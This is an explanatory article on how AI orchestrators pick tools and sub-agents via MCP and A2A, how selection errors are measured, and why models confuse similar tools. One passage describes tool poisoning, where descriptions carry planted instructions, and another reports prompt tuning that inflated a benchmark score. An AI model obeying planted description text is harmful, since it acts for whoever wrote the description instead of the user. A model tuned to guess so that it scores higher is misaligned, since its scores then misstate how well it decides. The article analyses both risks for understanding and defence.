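# Misrouting and tool confusion in multi-agent AI systems

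## How an orchestrator chooses a tool or an agent

Misrouting and tool confusion are selection errors in AI systems that can call many tools or other AI agents. In tool confusion, the system calls a tool that does not fit the request when one that does is available. In misrouting, it sends a task to an agent that is not suited or not meant to handle it. Both begin with a language model choosing from a list, mainly by reading each entry's name and description.

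A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. On its own, it can only write. Granados (2026) explains in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that the model suggests the steps, while the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email. Developers automate these steps by giving the model tools, which are functions it can call. The model receives a name, a description and a list of parameters for each tool.

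A language-model agent is a model with tools, plus the software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results to it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this software "scaffolding" and notes that many agents work in a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and plans again.

Companies also combine agents. In one standard arrangement, a model or program called the orchestrator receives a request and decides which tool or agent handles each part. The agents that carry out the parts are called sub-agents, and the transfer of a task to one of them, with its instructions and context, is called a handoff. Reid and colleagues point out that a poor choice of specialists affects all the agents further down, which have little chance of noticing because they generally cannot see the full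 task. If a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance, the model does not make this choice.

### One request through the system

Suppose a company runs an office assistant, and an employee types "tell the team about Monday's deadline". The orchestrator has four candidates.

| Candidate | Kind | Description |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Tool | Send an email to one or more people. |
| `email_group` | Tool | Send a message to every member of a named group. |
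| General assistant | Sub-agent | Handles everyday office requests, including messages, documents and planning. |
| Calendar agent | Sub-agent | Manages meetings, reminders and deadlines for the team. |

The employee wants one message to reach everybody on the team, so `email_group` is the right choice.

Before the model can choose a tool, the application has to find out which tools are available. One widely used method is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and that servers use to offer tools to AI applications. The current version is dated 28 July 2026. The application sends each server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition's `name` identifies the tool, its `description` explains what the tool does, and its `inputSchema` gives the parameters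 and their types in a standard notation, JSON Schema. A definition can also include a `title` and `icons` for display to people, an `outputSchema` for the form of the results, and `annotations` about the tool's behaviour. A draft on the Model Context Protocol site marks the description as optional, so the model might have only a tool's name and parameters to go by.

The definition of `email_group` could look like this:

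```json
{
  "name": "email_group",
  "description": "Send a message to every member of a named group.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "group": { "type": "string", "description": "Name of the group" },
      "body": { "type": "string", "description": "Text of the message" }
    },
    "required": ["group", "body"]
  }
}
```

The application then copies some or all of the definitions into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input. The context also includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the employee's request. The model continues that text with either an answer or a tool call. A call consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Here the tool is `email_group`, and the arguments are "project team" as the group and a sentence about Monday as the body.

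The model only writes the call; the application receives it and can ask the employee to confirm it. Under the specification, a person should always be able to refuse. The application then sends the call to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs the function and returns the result with an `isError` marker that shows whether the call failed. The application adds this result to the context, and the model writes another call or tells the employee that the message has been sent.

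The Model Context Protocol (MCP) prescribes the messages for listing and calling tools, but very little about how to choose between them. Its specification describes tools as "model-controlled", and no step of the protocol compares the candidates or checks that the chosen one fits the request. The model chooses a tool by writing its name. The choice is somewhat erratic because applications usually sample the model's output with some randomness. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may act differently under identical conditions, and that a small change of phrasing can alter its behaviour considerably.

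The catalogue, the full set of tools or agents from which the orchestrator can choose, can also differ between employees. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists among its changes since the November 2025 version that a server's tool list no longer varies between connections. The list may still vary with the caller's permissions, so the model may have different tools to choose from when two colleagues type the same sentence. Tool names can also collide, because the specification calls for unique names only within each server. If the office's two email tools came from different suppliers, both could be named `send_email`. The application should then distinguish them, for example by adding a server prefix.

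### The same choice among agents

Agents have a parallel standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. According to the A2A specification, as reported in *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), MCP standardizes how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardizes how one agent delegates work to another. Version 1.0 of the protocol dates from March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

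An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes its identity and skills. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a version 1 card must give the agent's name, description and version, the addresses and formats through which others can reach it (`supportedInterfaces`), its optional protocol features (`capabilities`), the types of input and output it handles, and its `skills`. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and keywords, and may have example requests. Google trimmed the card for one of its products but kept the name, description, interfaces, version and skills, as Google Cloud's *AgentCard* shows.

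The card for the office's calendar agent might list a skill called "deadline tracking", with the keywords "deadline", "reminder" and "team" and the example "put Friday's report deadline in the team's calendar". The orchestrator's application fetches the card from a fixed location on the agent's domain, from a registry or from its own settings, and can put the text into the model's context beside the tool definitions. If the model picks the calendar agent, the application sends it a message. The agent replies directly or opens a task, which the application can follow until it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The agent's output goes back to the orchestrator.

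This process works like the MCP loop, except that the list contains agents instead of tools and the orchestrator can find out little about them. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents work together based on the capabilities they declare and need not reveal their internal state, memory or tools. The orchestrator therefore cannot look up whether the calendar agent can send email. It has only the agent's card, which the agent's owner wrote.

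The handoff also loses the identity of the person asking, which a tool inside the same application might have had. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, report in Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol does not carry it, though they put three of their own assistant's specialists behind A2A and would do so again. In the office example, identity matters because who is on "the team" depends on who typed the request.

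It is less clear how many orchestrators use agent cards in practice. Ghumare counts more than 150 organizations that support A2A, while Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found only 5 of 22 AI firms using it. An orchestrator does not need cards for sub-agents in its own application, since the developer can write their names and descriptions directly into its instructions. The model receives much the same information either way. *AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a design for a small model that dispatches requests to agents, represents each agent as a name, a description and a schema of arguments, which are also the main parts of a tool definition.

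### The words that could decide

The word "tell" in the employee's sentence has a close equivalent in the descriptions of both email tools, which send things to people. "Team" and "deadline" appear in neither of those descriptions, but both appear in almost the same form in the calendar agent's description, and its card repeats them as keywords. If the model gives most weight to the subject of the request, the calendar agent looks right. If it gives most weight to the act requested, the email tools look right, and the choice between them depends on whether "the team" is closer to "one or more people" or to "a named group". The general assistant's description also covers the request, as it does nearly everything.

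Language models do far more than count shared words, and many would choose correctly here. Still, small edits could change the choice. It would help to add "such as a team" to the description of `email_group` and to note on the calendar agent's card that it does not send messages.

Edits of this kind have such a large effect because both developers and models rely on tool descriptions. For developers, a description is documentation. The MCP specification calls it a "human-readable description of functionality", and a person who reads it can question it or check elsewhere. For the model, the description is part of the input from which it generates its next words, which may be the name of a tool. A mistaken description can therefore change what the system does, whereas a mistaken comment in an ordinary program doesn't affect how the program runs.

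The standards make use of this. The Model Context Protocol specification advises that if a tool creates something temporary, such as a shopping basket, its description should state how long that thing lasts, so that the model can see this when deciding whether to create one. In A2A, the description in an agent's card is meant to help "users and other agents" understand the agent's purpose. Ghumare writes that a routing agent reads skills when it decides whether to send work at all, so the examples are closer to product copy than to documentation. That is sound advice for an agent's owner who wants to receive work, but it is a little worrying for routing, because whoever writes a description often has an interest in the choice it informs.

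### Kinds of error

Cheng and colleagues split the routing decision into two stages, which is a handy way of sorting what can go wrong. The router first picks an action *y*: call one agent, plan a sequence of several, answer directly, or escalate, which means declining or deferring the request on grounds such as safety or authorization. For a call, it then fills in the agent *c* and the arguments *a*. With *x* standing for the request, the candidates and any other context, and with the parts that a single call does not need left out, their factorization is

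$$p(y, c, a \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(c, a \mid x, y)$$

A mistake in *y* produces an unnecessary call or omits a necessary one. A mistake in *c* sends the work to the wrong tool or agent, and a mistake in *a* spoils an otherwise correct call. An invented tool is a value of *c* that isn't on the list. The AgentGate formulation excludes such values by definition, but a model that writes free text can produce one unless the application prevents it.

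| Error | In the office example | What the software reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | `send_email` to one colleague, when the whole team should hear | Success |
| Invented tool | A call to `notify_team`, which no server offers | "Unknown tool" error |
| Omitted tool | The model replies that it has told the team, and has called nothing | Nothing |
| Needless call | The message goes out, and the model also books a meeting | Success |
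| Right tool, wrong arguments | `email_group` with "all staff" as the group | Success, if that group exists |
| Wrong agent | The calendar agent enters the deadline and sends no message | A completed task |

MCP reports errors in two ways. An unknown tool leads to a protocol error, which a model is less likely to repair. An argument that fails validation, such as a date in the wrong format, leads to an error message inside the result, which the application should show to the model so that it can try again. Both mechanisms catch only calls that the server cannot carry out, so a misrouted call that it can carry out comes back as a success. An A2A agent can reject a task, which would expose some misrouting, but it must first recognize that the task belongs elsewhere, and it may have only a fragment to judge by. Counting error messages in a system's logs will therefore miss most tool confusion.

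An error in one category can also cause an error in another. If the model picks `send_email` for the team message, it needs addresses that the employee never gave. It might prompt the employee for them, or it might invent them, which adds a second error to the wrong choice of tool.

### Where the errors come from

Identifying an error does not explain its cause. The least blameworthy cause is ambiguity, which can be in the request or the catalogue. An employee who asks to "tell" "the team" may mean five people or fifty, and may expect an email or a calendar entry. In the catalogue, the two email tools overlap by design. If `send_email` also accepted a group's address, either tool would be a correct choice.

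Promotional wording works differently because it makes the model more likely to choose an agent without changing what the agent can do. For example, the general assistant's owner might change its description to "the best choice for any office request". Exaggerated agent cards can draw work in the same way. The assistant's new description need not be false, but it compares the assistant with other candidates, which the owner is in no position to judge.

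A malicious description goes further and contains instructions for the model to do something the user did not request. This is called tool poisoning. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists it as a threat to both MCP tool descriptions and A2A agent cards, along with names that imitate those of legitimate tools or agents. The weakness is that a description can contain both information about the tool and instructions to the model, and the model receives both in the same context, as the same kind of text.

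There is no sharp boundary between promotion and malice, since an attacker may only want to attract calls. All three causes can also look alike in a log. If the general assistant received the message about Monday's deadline, the cause could be overlapping wording, a boast or a planted instruction. To find out which, an investigator needs the exact descriptions that were in the model's context at the time, and must rerun the request with the suspect words changed, enough times to distinguish a real difference from chance.

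## How selection accuracy is measured

Researchers measure tool selection by giving a model many requests and comparing its tool calls with an answer key of suitable tools. The score depends heavily on how they count matches.

Exact-match accuracy is the share of requests on which the model's calls exactly match the answer key. Many benchmarks also require the arguments to match, so a call to the right tool with the wrong group name scores zero. Exact match gives no credit for a partly correct answer and doesn't show whether the model called too many tools or too few.

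Precision and recall keep those two faults apart. Precision is the share of the model's calls that are valid, and recall is the share of the valid tools that the model called. If $C$ is the set of tools that the model called and $V$ is the set of valid ones,

$$P = \frac{|C \cap V|}{|C|}, \qquad R = \frac{|C \cap V|}{|V|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either of them is low. Suppose the employee in the office example wants to message the team and add the deadline to the calendar. The valid tools are `email_group` and `add_event`, but the model calls `email_group` and `send_email`. One of its two calls is valid, so precision is 0.5. It called one of the two valid tools, so recall is also 0.5. F1 is therefore 0.5, while exact-match accuracy is zero.

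When a tool catalogue is large, the application may search it first and show the model a shortlist of K candidates. Success at K is the share of requests for which the shortlist contains at least one suitable tool. It measures only the search, since the model can still choose badly from a good shortlist.

### What the main benchmarks test

The usual benchmark is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao et al., 2025). In its basic tasks, the model receives a request and some function definitions. The scorer parses the model's call into a syntax tree and checks the function name and arguments against the answer key, without running the function. Version 4 has several groups of tasks, and *Agent-Reflex* (2026) reports results for each. The "non-live" group contains curated single requests, and the "live" group contains requests from users. In the irrelevance group, no function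 fits the request, so the model should call none. Other groups test web search, memory and conversations of several turns.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026 on 309 of the single-request entries. An entry counted as correct only if every required call was present with the right arguments. With ordinary tool calls, scores ranged from 66.7% for GPT-5-nano to 86.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.5%. The three GPT-5.6 models scored between 72% and 76%, below the 81.9% scored by GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

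OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become worse at choosing tools over those 20 months. When the models wrote their calls as Python code instead, the GPT-5.6 models rose to between 80% and 84%, while GPT-4o fell to 55.0% because it wrote line breaks that made its scripts crash. Patel and colleagues give margins of error of four to five points for most models and warn against reading much into any single result, but the call format changed some scores by more than ten points. This kind of exact-match score depends on both the choice of tool and the handling of arguments and syntax, and does not separate their effects.

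Scores are much lower on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where a scripted user makes a series of requests in a simulated environment such as a file system or a trading account. GPT-5.4 scored 79.3% on Patel and colleagues' single requests, but 34.0% on the 800 multi-turn items when Liu and Han (2026) tested it for *Asking Earns Nothing*. The gap is wider for the base model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which scored 88.0% on non-live tasks and 21.9% on multi-turn ones. Liu and Han found that some of the drop comes from the scoring.

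MetaTool, a benchmark from 2023, tests two difficult choices separately. Its similar-tool task places the right tool among close alternatives, which directly tests tool confusion. Its no-suitable-tool task leaves the right tool out, so the model should pick none. The 2023 scores are out of date, but the design is still useful. BFCL also has a group of tasks where no tool fits, but it has no group that separates similar tools from dissimilar ones.

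LiveMCPBench tests a more realistic situation, in which the model must find its tools among many real MCP servers. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 70 servers with 527 tools and wrote 95 everyday tasks, such as summarizing the news and saving it as a PDF. The agent searches the catalogue, sees the five best matches and can search again. A second language model then judges whether the agent completed the task, using a list of key points that a solution must satisfy. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 78.95% of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 52.63%, while most of the 12 models fell between 30% and 50%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to how current ones perform.

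*MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks across 36 real servers and 220 tools. Each task comes with distractors, which are plausible tools that the task does not need. The scorer checks the agent's answer against separate factual claims and gives partial credit for each. This makes it a stronger basis for comparing models than a benchmark of 95 pass-or-fail tasks, though the score depends only indirectly on which tools the agent picked. MCPAgentBench also adds distractors and has a much larger catalogue, with 9,714 servers and 20,000 tools according to *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026).

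### How error studies divide the failures

A success rate does not show what went wrong, so some researchers classify the failures. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines seven types of error and looks for them in 150 requests about subjects such as films, patents and spaceflight. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) separates errors of selection from errors in the arguments. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses five types, one of which covers faults outside the model, such as a connection timeout. The categories in the three schemes overlap but do not match exactly.

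| What went wrong | ToolScan | International Tool Calling | CRITICTOOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real tool that does not fit | No type of its own | No type of its own | Tool selection error |
| An invented tool | Incorrect function name | Hallucinated tool | Tool hallucination error |
| An omitted tool | Insufficient API calls | Missing tool | No type of its own |
| A needless call | Repeated API calls, if identical | Extra tool | No type of its own |
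| Wrong arguments | Incorrect argument value, name or type | Incorrect, missing or extra parameter | Parameter key or value error |
| Unreadable output | Invalid format | Separate format score | No type of its own |
| A fault outside the model | No type of its own | No type of its own | Environment error |

Only CRITICTOOL has an error type for tool confusion, the top row of the table. ToolScan's "incorrect function name" covers only names that are not on the list, so it excludes a poor choice between two real tools. Kokane and colleagues found that insufficient calls were the most common error. They attribute this to some models stopping after the first part of a request, and to others failing to tell similar functions apart and ignoring a condition in the request. The count of insufficient calls therefore includes both tool confusion and plain omission. The models date from 2023 to early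 2025, and the best, GPT-4, completed 73% of the requests.

The International Tool Calling dataset, from March 2026, is much larger. It contains 17,540 tasks in 29 languages and 3,571 working APIs, the interfaces through which programs use online services. Zhang and Zhu tested 24 models on 1,750 of the tasks. GPT-4o had the highest F1 for selection, 89.0%, but its F1 fell to 81.6% when the parameters also had to be right.

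Omitted tools were the most common selection error in all 24 models, making up 50% to 94% of the total. Of GPT-4o's selection errors, 50% were omissions and 47% were invented tools. Gemini 2.0 Pro, with an F1 of 83.9%, invented no tools, and 86% of its errors were omissions. A list of permitted tool names would therefore stop GPT-4o from inventing tools but would not reduce Gemini's errors.

These percentages are shares of the errors, so they do not measure how often a model omits a tool. The extent of tool confusion is also unclear, because if a model calls `send_email` in place of `email_group`, the right tool is missing and the wrong one is extra, and the error could reasonably count as either or both. The models are also old, and such scores can change quickly. When Zhang and Zhu trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rest of the dataset, its F1 for selection rose from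 53.2% to 97.8%.

Figures for "tool selection errors" are only loosely comparable between studies, because the phrase may describe quite different behaviour in each. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), which combined the categories of 27 papers, merged ToolScan's invented function names with BFCL's wrong numbers of calls because both concern which tool to call. This grouping is sensible for a survey.

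### Why a score can mislead

More than one tool may be valid. For example, if `send_email` accepted a group's address, either email tool would work. If the key lists both tools and the model calls only `email_group`, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67, although it did everything the employee wanted, because the formulas count every valid tool as required. If the key lists only `send_email`, the same correct call scores zero. ToolScan avoids part of this problem because its annotators recorded several routes to each goal, and the scorer uses the one closest to the model's route.

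BFCL's multi-turn tasks have one reference route each. *Forethought* (2026) reports that three annotators spent about 89 hours reviewing failed runs and repeatedly found outputs that had completed the task. Some reached the required state by another valid path, and others differed only in formatting. The annotators may not have been independent of the systems they reviewed, so the corrected scores deserve some caution. But Liu and Han also found 31 items with faulty answer keys, and they cite an 18.5% disagreement rate between scorers and people across four tool-calling leaderboards, including BFCL. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes cases where the benchmark fails a run that achieved the user's goal from cases where it passes a run that did not.

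A score on single requests is a poor guide to performance on long tasks. If a model gets each call right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get ten calls in a row right about 60% of the time and twenty about 36% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because an agent can notice a mistake and repair it, or a wrong result can spoil every later step. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that single-turn selection has made substantial and credible progress, but that performance falls considerably when a model must keep track of earlier turns or decide whether to call a tool at all.

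That last decision exposed an odd gap in BFCL's scoring. In two of the four multi-turn categories, one turn lacks a value or function that the model needs. By the benchmark's own definition, the model should then ask the user or say what is missing. Yet the scorer skips that turn, so the model gets no credit for asking and no penalty on that turn for guessing. If it asks a second question, it fails the item because the scripted user never replies.

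Liu and Han scored the decision whether to act by comparing a model's behaviour on complete requests and on copies with one piece of information removed. They used 223 pairs in which the request called for an action that changes something, such as placing an order or writing a file. A model that always acts or never acts scores 50%. GPT-5.4 attempted the action on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, for an average of 80.7%. This was the highest score of seven models, but BFCL's official score on the same items ranked GPT-5.4 sixth. When Liu and Han added a line to the prompt telling GPT-5.4 not to ask, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, with no detectable improvement in its decisions. Tuning an assistant to this leaderboard could therefore lead it to guess missing information, such as which stock to buy.

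A correct call may not complete the task. Patel and colleagues tested models with stand-in functions that returned their own arguments, so execution could not fail. LiveMCPBench uses real tools, and Mo and colleagues describe an agent that chose a suitable tool but gave up on a news summary after a network timeout. They examined failures from two Claude models and found that nearly half arose because the search did not return a suitable tool for a reasonable query. An exact-match test that gives the model a few tool definitions would not have revealed these search failures.

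Judging the outcome solves that problem but adds another source of error. The model that judged LiveMCPBench agreed with human reviewers about 80% of the time. Disagreements most often arose because the judge accepted an agent's mistaken conclusion that it had finished the task or had information it lacked. Differences of a few points on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

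### When 99% success is no better than chance

Success at K has a weakness of its own: it can only stay the same or rise as the shortlist grows. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, argue that a search can reach nearly perfect success while doing no better than a random draw. They propose comparing the observed success rate with the rate that chance alone would give. For a catalogue of $N$ tools, of which $R$ suit the request, a random shortlist of $K$ tools contains at least one suitable tool with probability

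$$P_{\text{rand}} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-R}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

The fraction is the chance that all $K$ draws miss. The "bits over random" measure is $\log_2(P_{\text{obs}} / P_{\text{rand}})$, where $P_{\text{obs}}$ is the success rate of the actual search. At zero bits, the search does no better than chance, and each additional bit doubles its success rate relative to chance.

Repantis and colleagues apply this measure to an application with 58 tools, four of which suit a typical task. A random shortlist of five succeeds 31% of the time, so a perfect search can score at most 1.7 bits. A random shortlist of 20 succeeds 83% of the time, which lowers the maximum to 0.28 bits. If the application shows all 58 tools, success is certain and the score is zero. They conclude that even a perfect selector then has almost no advantage over chance, and that this explains why agents struggle with tool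 selection.

The arithmetic is right, and the warning about success at K is a good one, but the conclusion about agents does not follow. When K equals the whole catalogue, the shortlist always contains a suitable tool, so the measure falls to zero. The model still has to choose a tool from that shortlist, and the measure leaves out this step, which is where tool confusion occurs. A model that calls one of the 58 tools at random has a 4 in 58 chance of calling a suitable one, about 7%. A model that always calls a suitable tool beats chance by 3.9 bits.

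The result also depends heavily on what "suitable" means. Repantis and colleagues take four tools as typical without counting them in real tasks, and they treat the four as interchangeable. The chance of success looks very different if only one tool fits, or if the task needs all four:

| Tools in a random shortlist, out of 58 | Only one tool fits | Any of four will do | All four are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
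| 5 | 9% | 31% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 34% | 83% | 1.1% |
| 58 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

It is very difficult for a search to reliably put all four tools that a task needs into a shortlist of 20. The same shortlist would be much less impressive for the office message, where either of two email tools might do. Repantis and colleagues provide a version of their measure for tasks that need several items, but their tool example uses the "at least one" rule.

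The experimental evidence from Repantis and colleagues comes from text classification. They gave a language model either 10 or 100 retrieved newsgroup posts and asked it to choose the right category. With 100 posts, the search success rate rose from about 95% to 100%, but the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to 58% with another. Each figure is based on 50 questions, so the smaller drop is a difference of five answers. The experiment suggests that extra material can make the final choice less accurate even as the search score improves. It did not involve tools, and the researchers leave tests with complete agents to future work.

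In a small test of that kind in LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues lengthened the shortlist from one tool to five, and Claude Sonnet 4's task success rose from 64.21% to 78.95%. With ten tools, it stayed at 78.95%, so the extra five brought no measurable harm or benefit. Success at K could not have shown this because it never falls as K grows.

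## Why models confuse similar tools

Even when a short list contains the right tool, the model may call a similar one instead. *JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tools, `get_all_countries` and `get_countries_list`. Their descriptions overlap, and neither specifies when to prefer one tool over the other. For a request about investment analysis, the model called the more generic `get_all_countries` when it should have called `get_countries_list`.

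Neither `get_all_countries` nor `get_countries_list` suggests investing, so a human developer would probably have had to guess too. The fix was to add a short rule to each description, saying that `get_all_countries` is for general requests and `get_countries_list` is for requests about investing or markets. The model then chose the correct tool.

Repantis and colleagues cite Anthropic guidance that lists wrong tools and incorrect parameters as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names. It is less clear how often the text is at fault, as it was here, and how often the model has all the information it needs and still chooses wrongly.

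### Three types of error

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) sort wrong choices into three types in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*. They focus mainly on small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

| Error type | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schema misalignment | Invents a plausible name that is not on the list | Writes `get_weather` when the list has only `weather_lookup` |
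| Functional confusion | Calls a real tool with a related function | Calls `send_sms` to send an email notification |
| Context understanding | Calls a real tool with an unrelated function | Calls `create_user` to delete an account |

Lee and colleagues attribute invented function names to patterns learned in training. A model sees many function names there, and it may write the usual name for that kind of function instead of the one provided.

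Functional confusion and context errors are both forms of tool confusion, but they need different fixes. A clearer tool description could help a model distinguish `send_sms` from `send_email`, but it is unlikely to help a model that creates an account when asked to delete one. Deciding which type an error belongs to also takes judgement, and Lee and colleagues left that decision to another language model, GPT-4.1-mini.

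### Attention to the right tool

*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) measured attention to test whether models choose the wrong tool because they overlook the right one in a crowded list. As a language model processes each token (a word or fragment of a word), components called attention heads each give a weight to every token so far. The weight determines how much information the head takes from that token.

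Chen treated each tool definition as one segment of the prompt and added up the weights on its tokens. If $A^{(\ell,h)}_{q,k}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $k$ while processing token $q$, the attention to a tool definition $T$ is

$$m(T) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{k \in T} A^{(\ell,h)}_{q,k}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ is the number of heads in each. For the main result, $q$ is the last token of the prompt, so the measurement comes just before the model would start to write its call.

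Chen gave 300 requests from BFCL to each of three models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for 900 tasks in all. Chen computed how probable each candidate tool's name was as the start of the call, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable name as the model's choice, so the models did not write their calls freely. They chose correctly on 702 tasks and wrongly on 198.

In 80% of the 198 failures, the correct tool's definition received more attention than any other candidate's, compared with 21% expected by chance. The correct tool received less attention than the tool the model chose in only 10% of the failures. Chen concludes that the model usually "looks at" the right tool and that the error arises at the readout, where the network turns its internal state into a tool name.

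Chen then tried several repairs on the same 900 tasks. Two changed the prompt, one by moving the correct definition to the front and the other by including it twice. The others changed the computation inside the model.

| Repair | Failures fixed, of 198 | Correct choices broken, of 702 | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| Move the correct definition to the front | 36 (18%) | 36 (5%) | 78.0% |
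| Include the correct definition twice | 33 (17%) | 29 (4%) | 78.4% |
| Raise the output score of the correct name | 117 (59%) | 0 | 91.0% |
| Raise attention to the correct definition | 180 (91%) | 19 (3%) | 95.9% |
| Push the internal state towards the correct tool | 180 (91%) | 13 (2%) | 96.6% |

Moving the correct definition to the front caused as many wrong choices as it corrected. The changes inside the model worked far better, and Chen takes this contrast as evidence that the fault lies at the readout, not in the prompt.

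The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Every repair in the table depended on knowing the right tool, as Chen acknowledges, and the internal ones pushed the model directly towards that answer. Raising the score of the correct name enough would fix almost any wrong choice, whatever caused it.

A selector that works without the answer key provides stronger evidence. When the model's two most probable tool names had similar probabilities, Chen chose whichever of the top three candidates received the most attention. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 89.9% on BFCL and from 75.9% to 90.7% on Seal-Tools, another tool-calling benchmark. It also rose by 8.5 to 12.6 points for four small models in a test with near-synonyms such as `get_current_weather` and `get_weather_forecast`. Attention therefore contains information about the right tool that is missing from the name probabilities.

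However, many of the 198 failures seem to come from how Chen scored the choice. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the right function on about 93% of the tasks and failed on only about 64, so they must have got at least two thirds of the 198 right. The selector's 89.9% is also below that 93%.

When the model wrote freely, it already chose the correct function name 93% of the time, so there was little left to gain. The best attention boost raised this to 95%, even with the answer key, while the share of fully correct calls fell slightly, from 63% to 61%. Chen limits the repair to the function's name because the arguments depend on the request and the model's reasoning. When Chen added the selector's choice to the prompt as a hint, the share of fully correct calls rose by 1.8 points, which is within the noise.

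The selector also failed in longer interactions, lowering accuracy by 27 points on scripted airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The attention boost still worked on those tasks, as well as on ten models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but the 80% figure comes only from the three models with 1.5 to 8 billion. The method requires access to a model's attention weights, so outside researchers cannot test it on the leading closed models.

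### Tool choice in the hidden state

Researchers can also study the choice by reading the hidden state, the set of numbers that a network computes for each token and passes from layer to layer. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took two or three example requests for each tool and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They averaged each tool's states to get its "tool vector". They then predicted which tool a new request needs by finding the tool vector closest to the request's hidden state.

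The same vectors can change the choice. If $\bar{h}_a$ and $\bar{h}_b$ are the vectors for tools $a$ and $b$, adding a multiple of their difference to the hidden state $h$ steers the model from $a$ towards $b$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Wu and colleagues tested steering on all 210 ordered pairs from a list of 15 made-up tools. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, it switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

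Part of this effect arises before the last layer. In the middle layers of three models, the steering vector switched more calls to the target tool than a vector that only raised the score of that tool's name. This supports the idea that a model represents the choice of tool before it begins to write.

Steering never switched a call between the near-synonyms `send_email` and `send_message`, whose tool vectors are nearly parallel. On a list of real APIs from five domains, it often moved the call to the right domain but reached the right API in only about a third of pairs. It never switched a call between two APIs in the same domain.

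Some of these failures occur because steering at the last layer affects only the first token that the model writes, so it cannot separate names that begin with the same token. Both `send_email` and `send_message` begin with "send", and the APIs in each domain also shared a first token. MetaTool's similar-tool lists are a better test of similarity itself. Steering switched most calls on those lists, but it switched fewer as the two tools became more alike.

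Chen cites this work as independent evidence that the fault occurs at the readout. But the work also suggests that, for very similar tools, the fault can occur before the readout. If the hidden states for two tools are almost the same, a better readout would do little to distinguish them. Chen's BFCL requests do not settle whether this happens, because they were not selected for having similar tools.

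Wu and colleagues found that a separate program that saw only the request could predict the tool about as well as one that read the model's hidden state. Being able to read the tool from the hidden state therefore does not show that the model has worked out which tool is right. The hidden state may partly reflect the topic of the request, which could also explain high attention to the right definition. Topic is not a full explanation, however, because steering between airline tools, which all share one topic, still switched about half of the calls in two models.

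The tool vectors can also help predict errors. A call is more likely to be wrong when the request is about equally close to two tool vectors. Given a randomly chosen wrong call and right call, this signal ranks the wrong one as riskier 61% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. These figures come from only 13 to 61 errors per model. Overriding the model's choice is riskier than issuing a warning. When Wu and colleagues replaced the model's calls with the tool predicted from the hidden state on 20 airline tasks, task success changed by anywhere from a 30-point drop to a 5-point gain.

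### Rewriting the descriptions

Most developers can change the text a model receives but not its hidden states. JTPRO, the system from the countries example, automates edits to that text. It runs the model on a small batch of requests whose correct calls are known. A second language model reads the errors and proposes changes to the general instructions and to the descriptions of the tools involved. JTPRO adds these changes to the best version so far and moves rules that many tools share, such as date formats, into the general instructions. It keeps a new version only if the score improves on the batch and holds up on separate validation requests.

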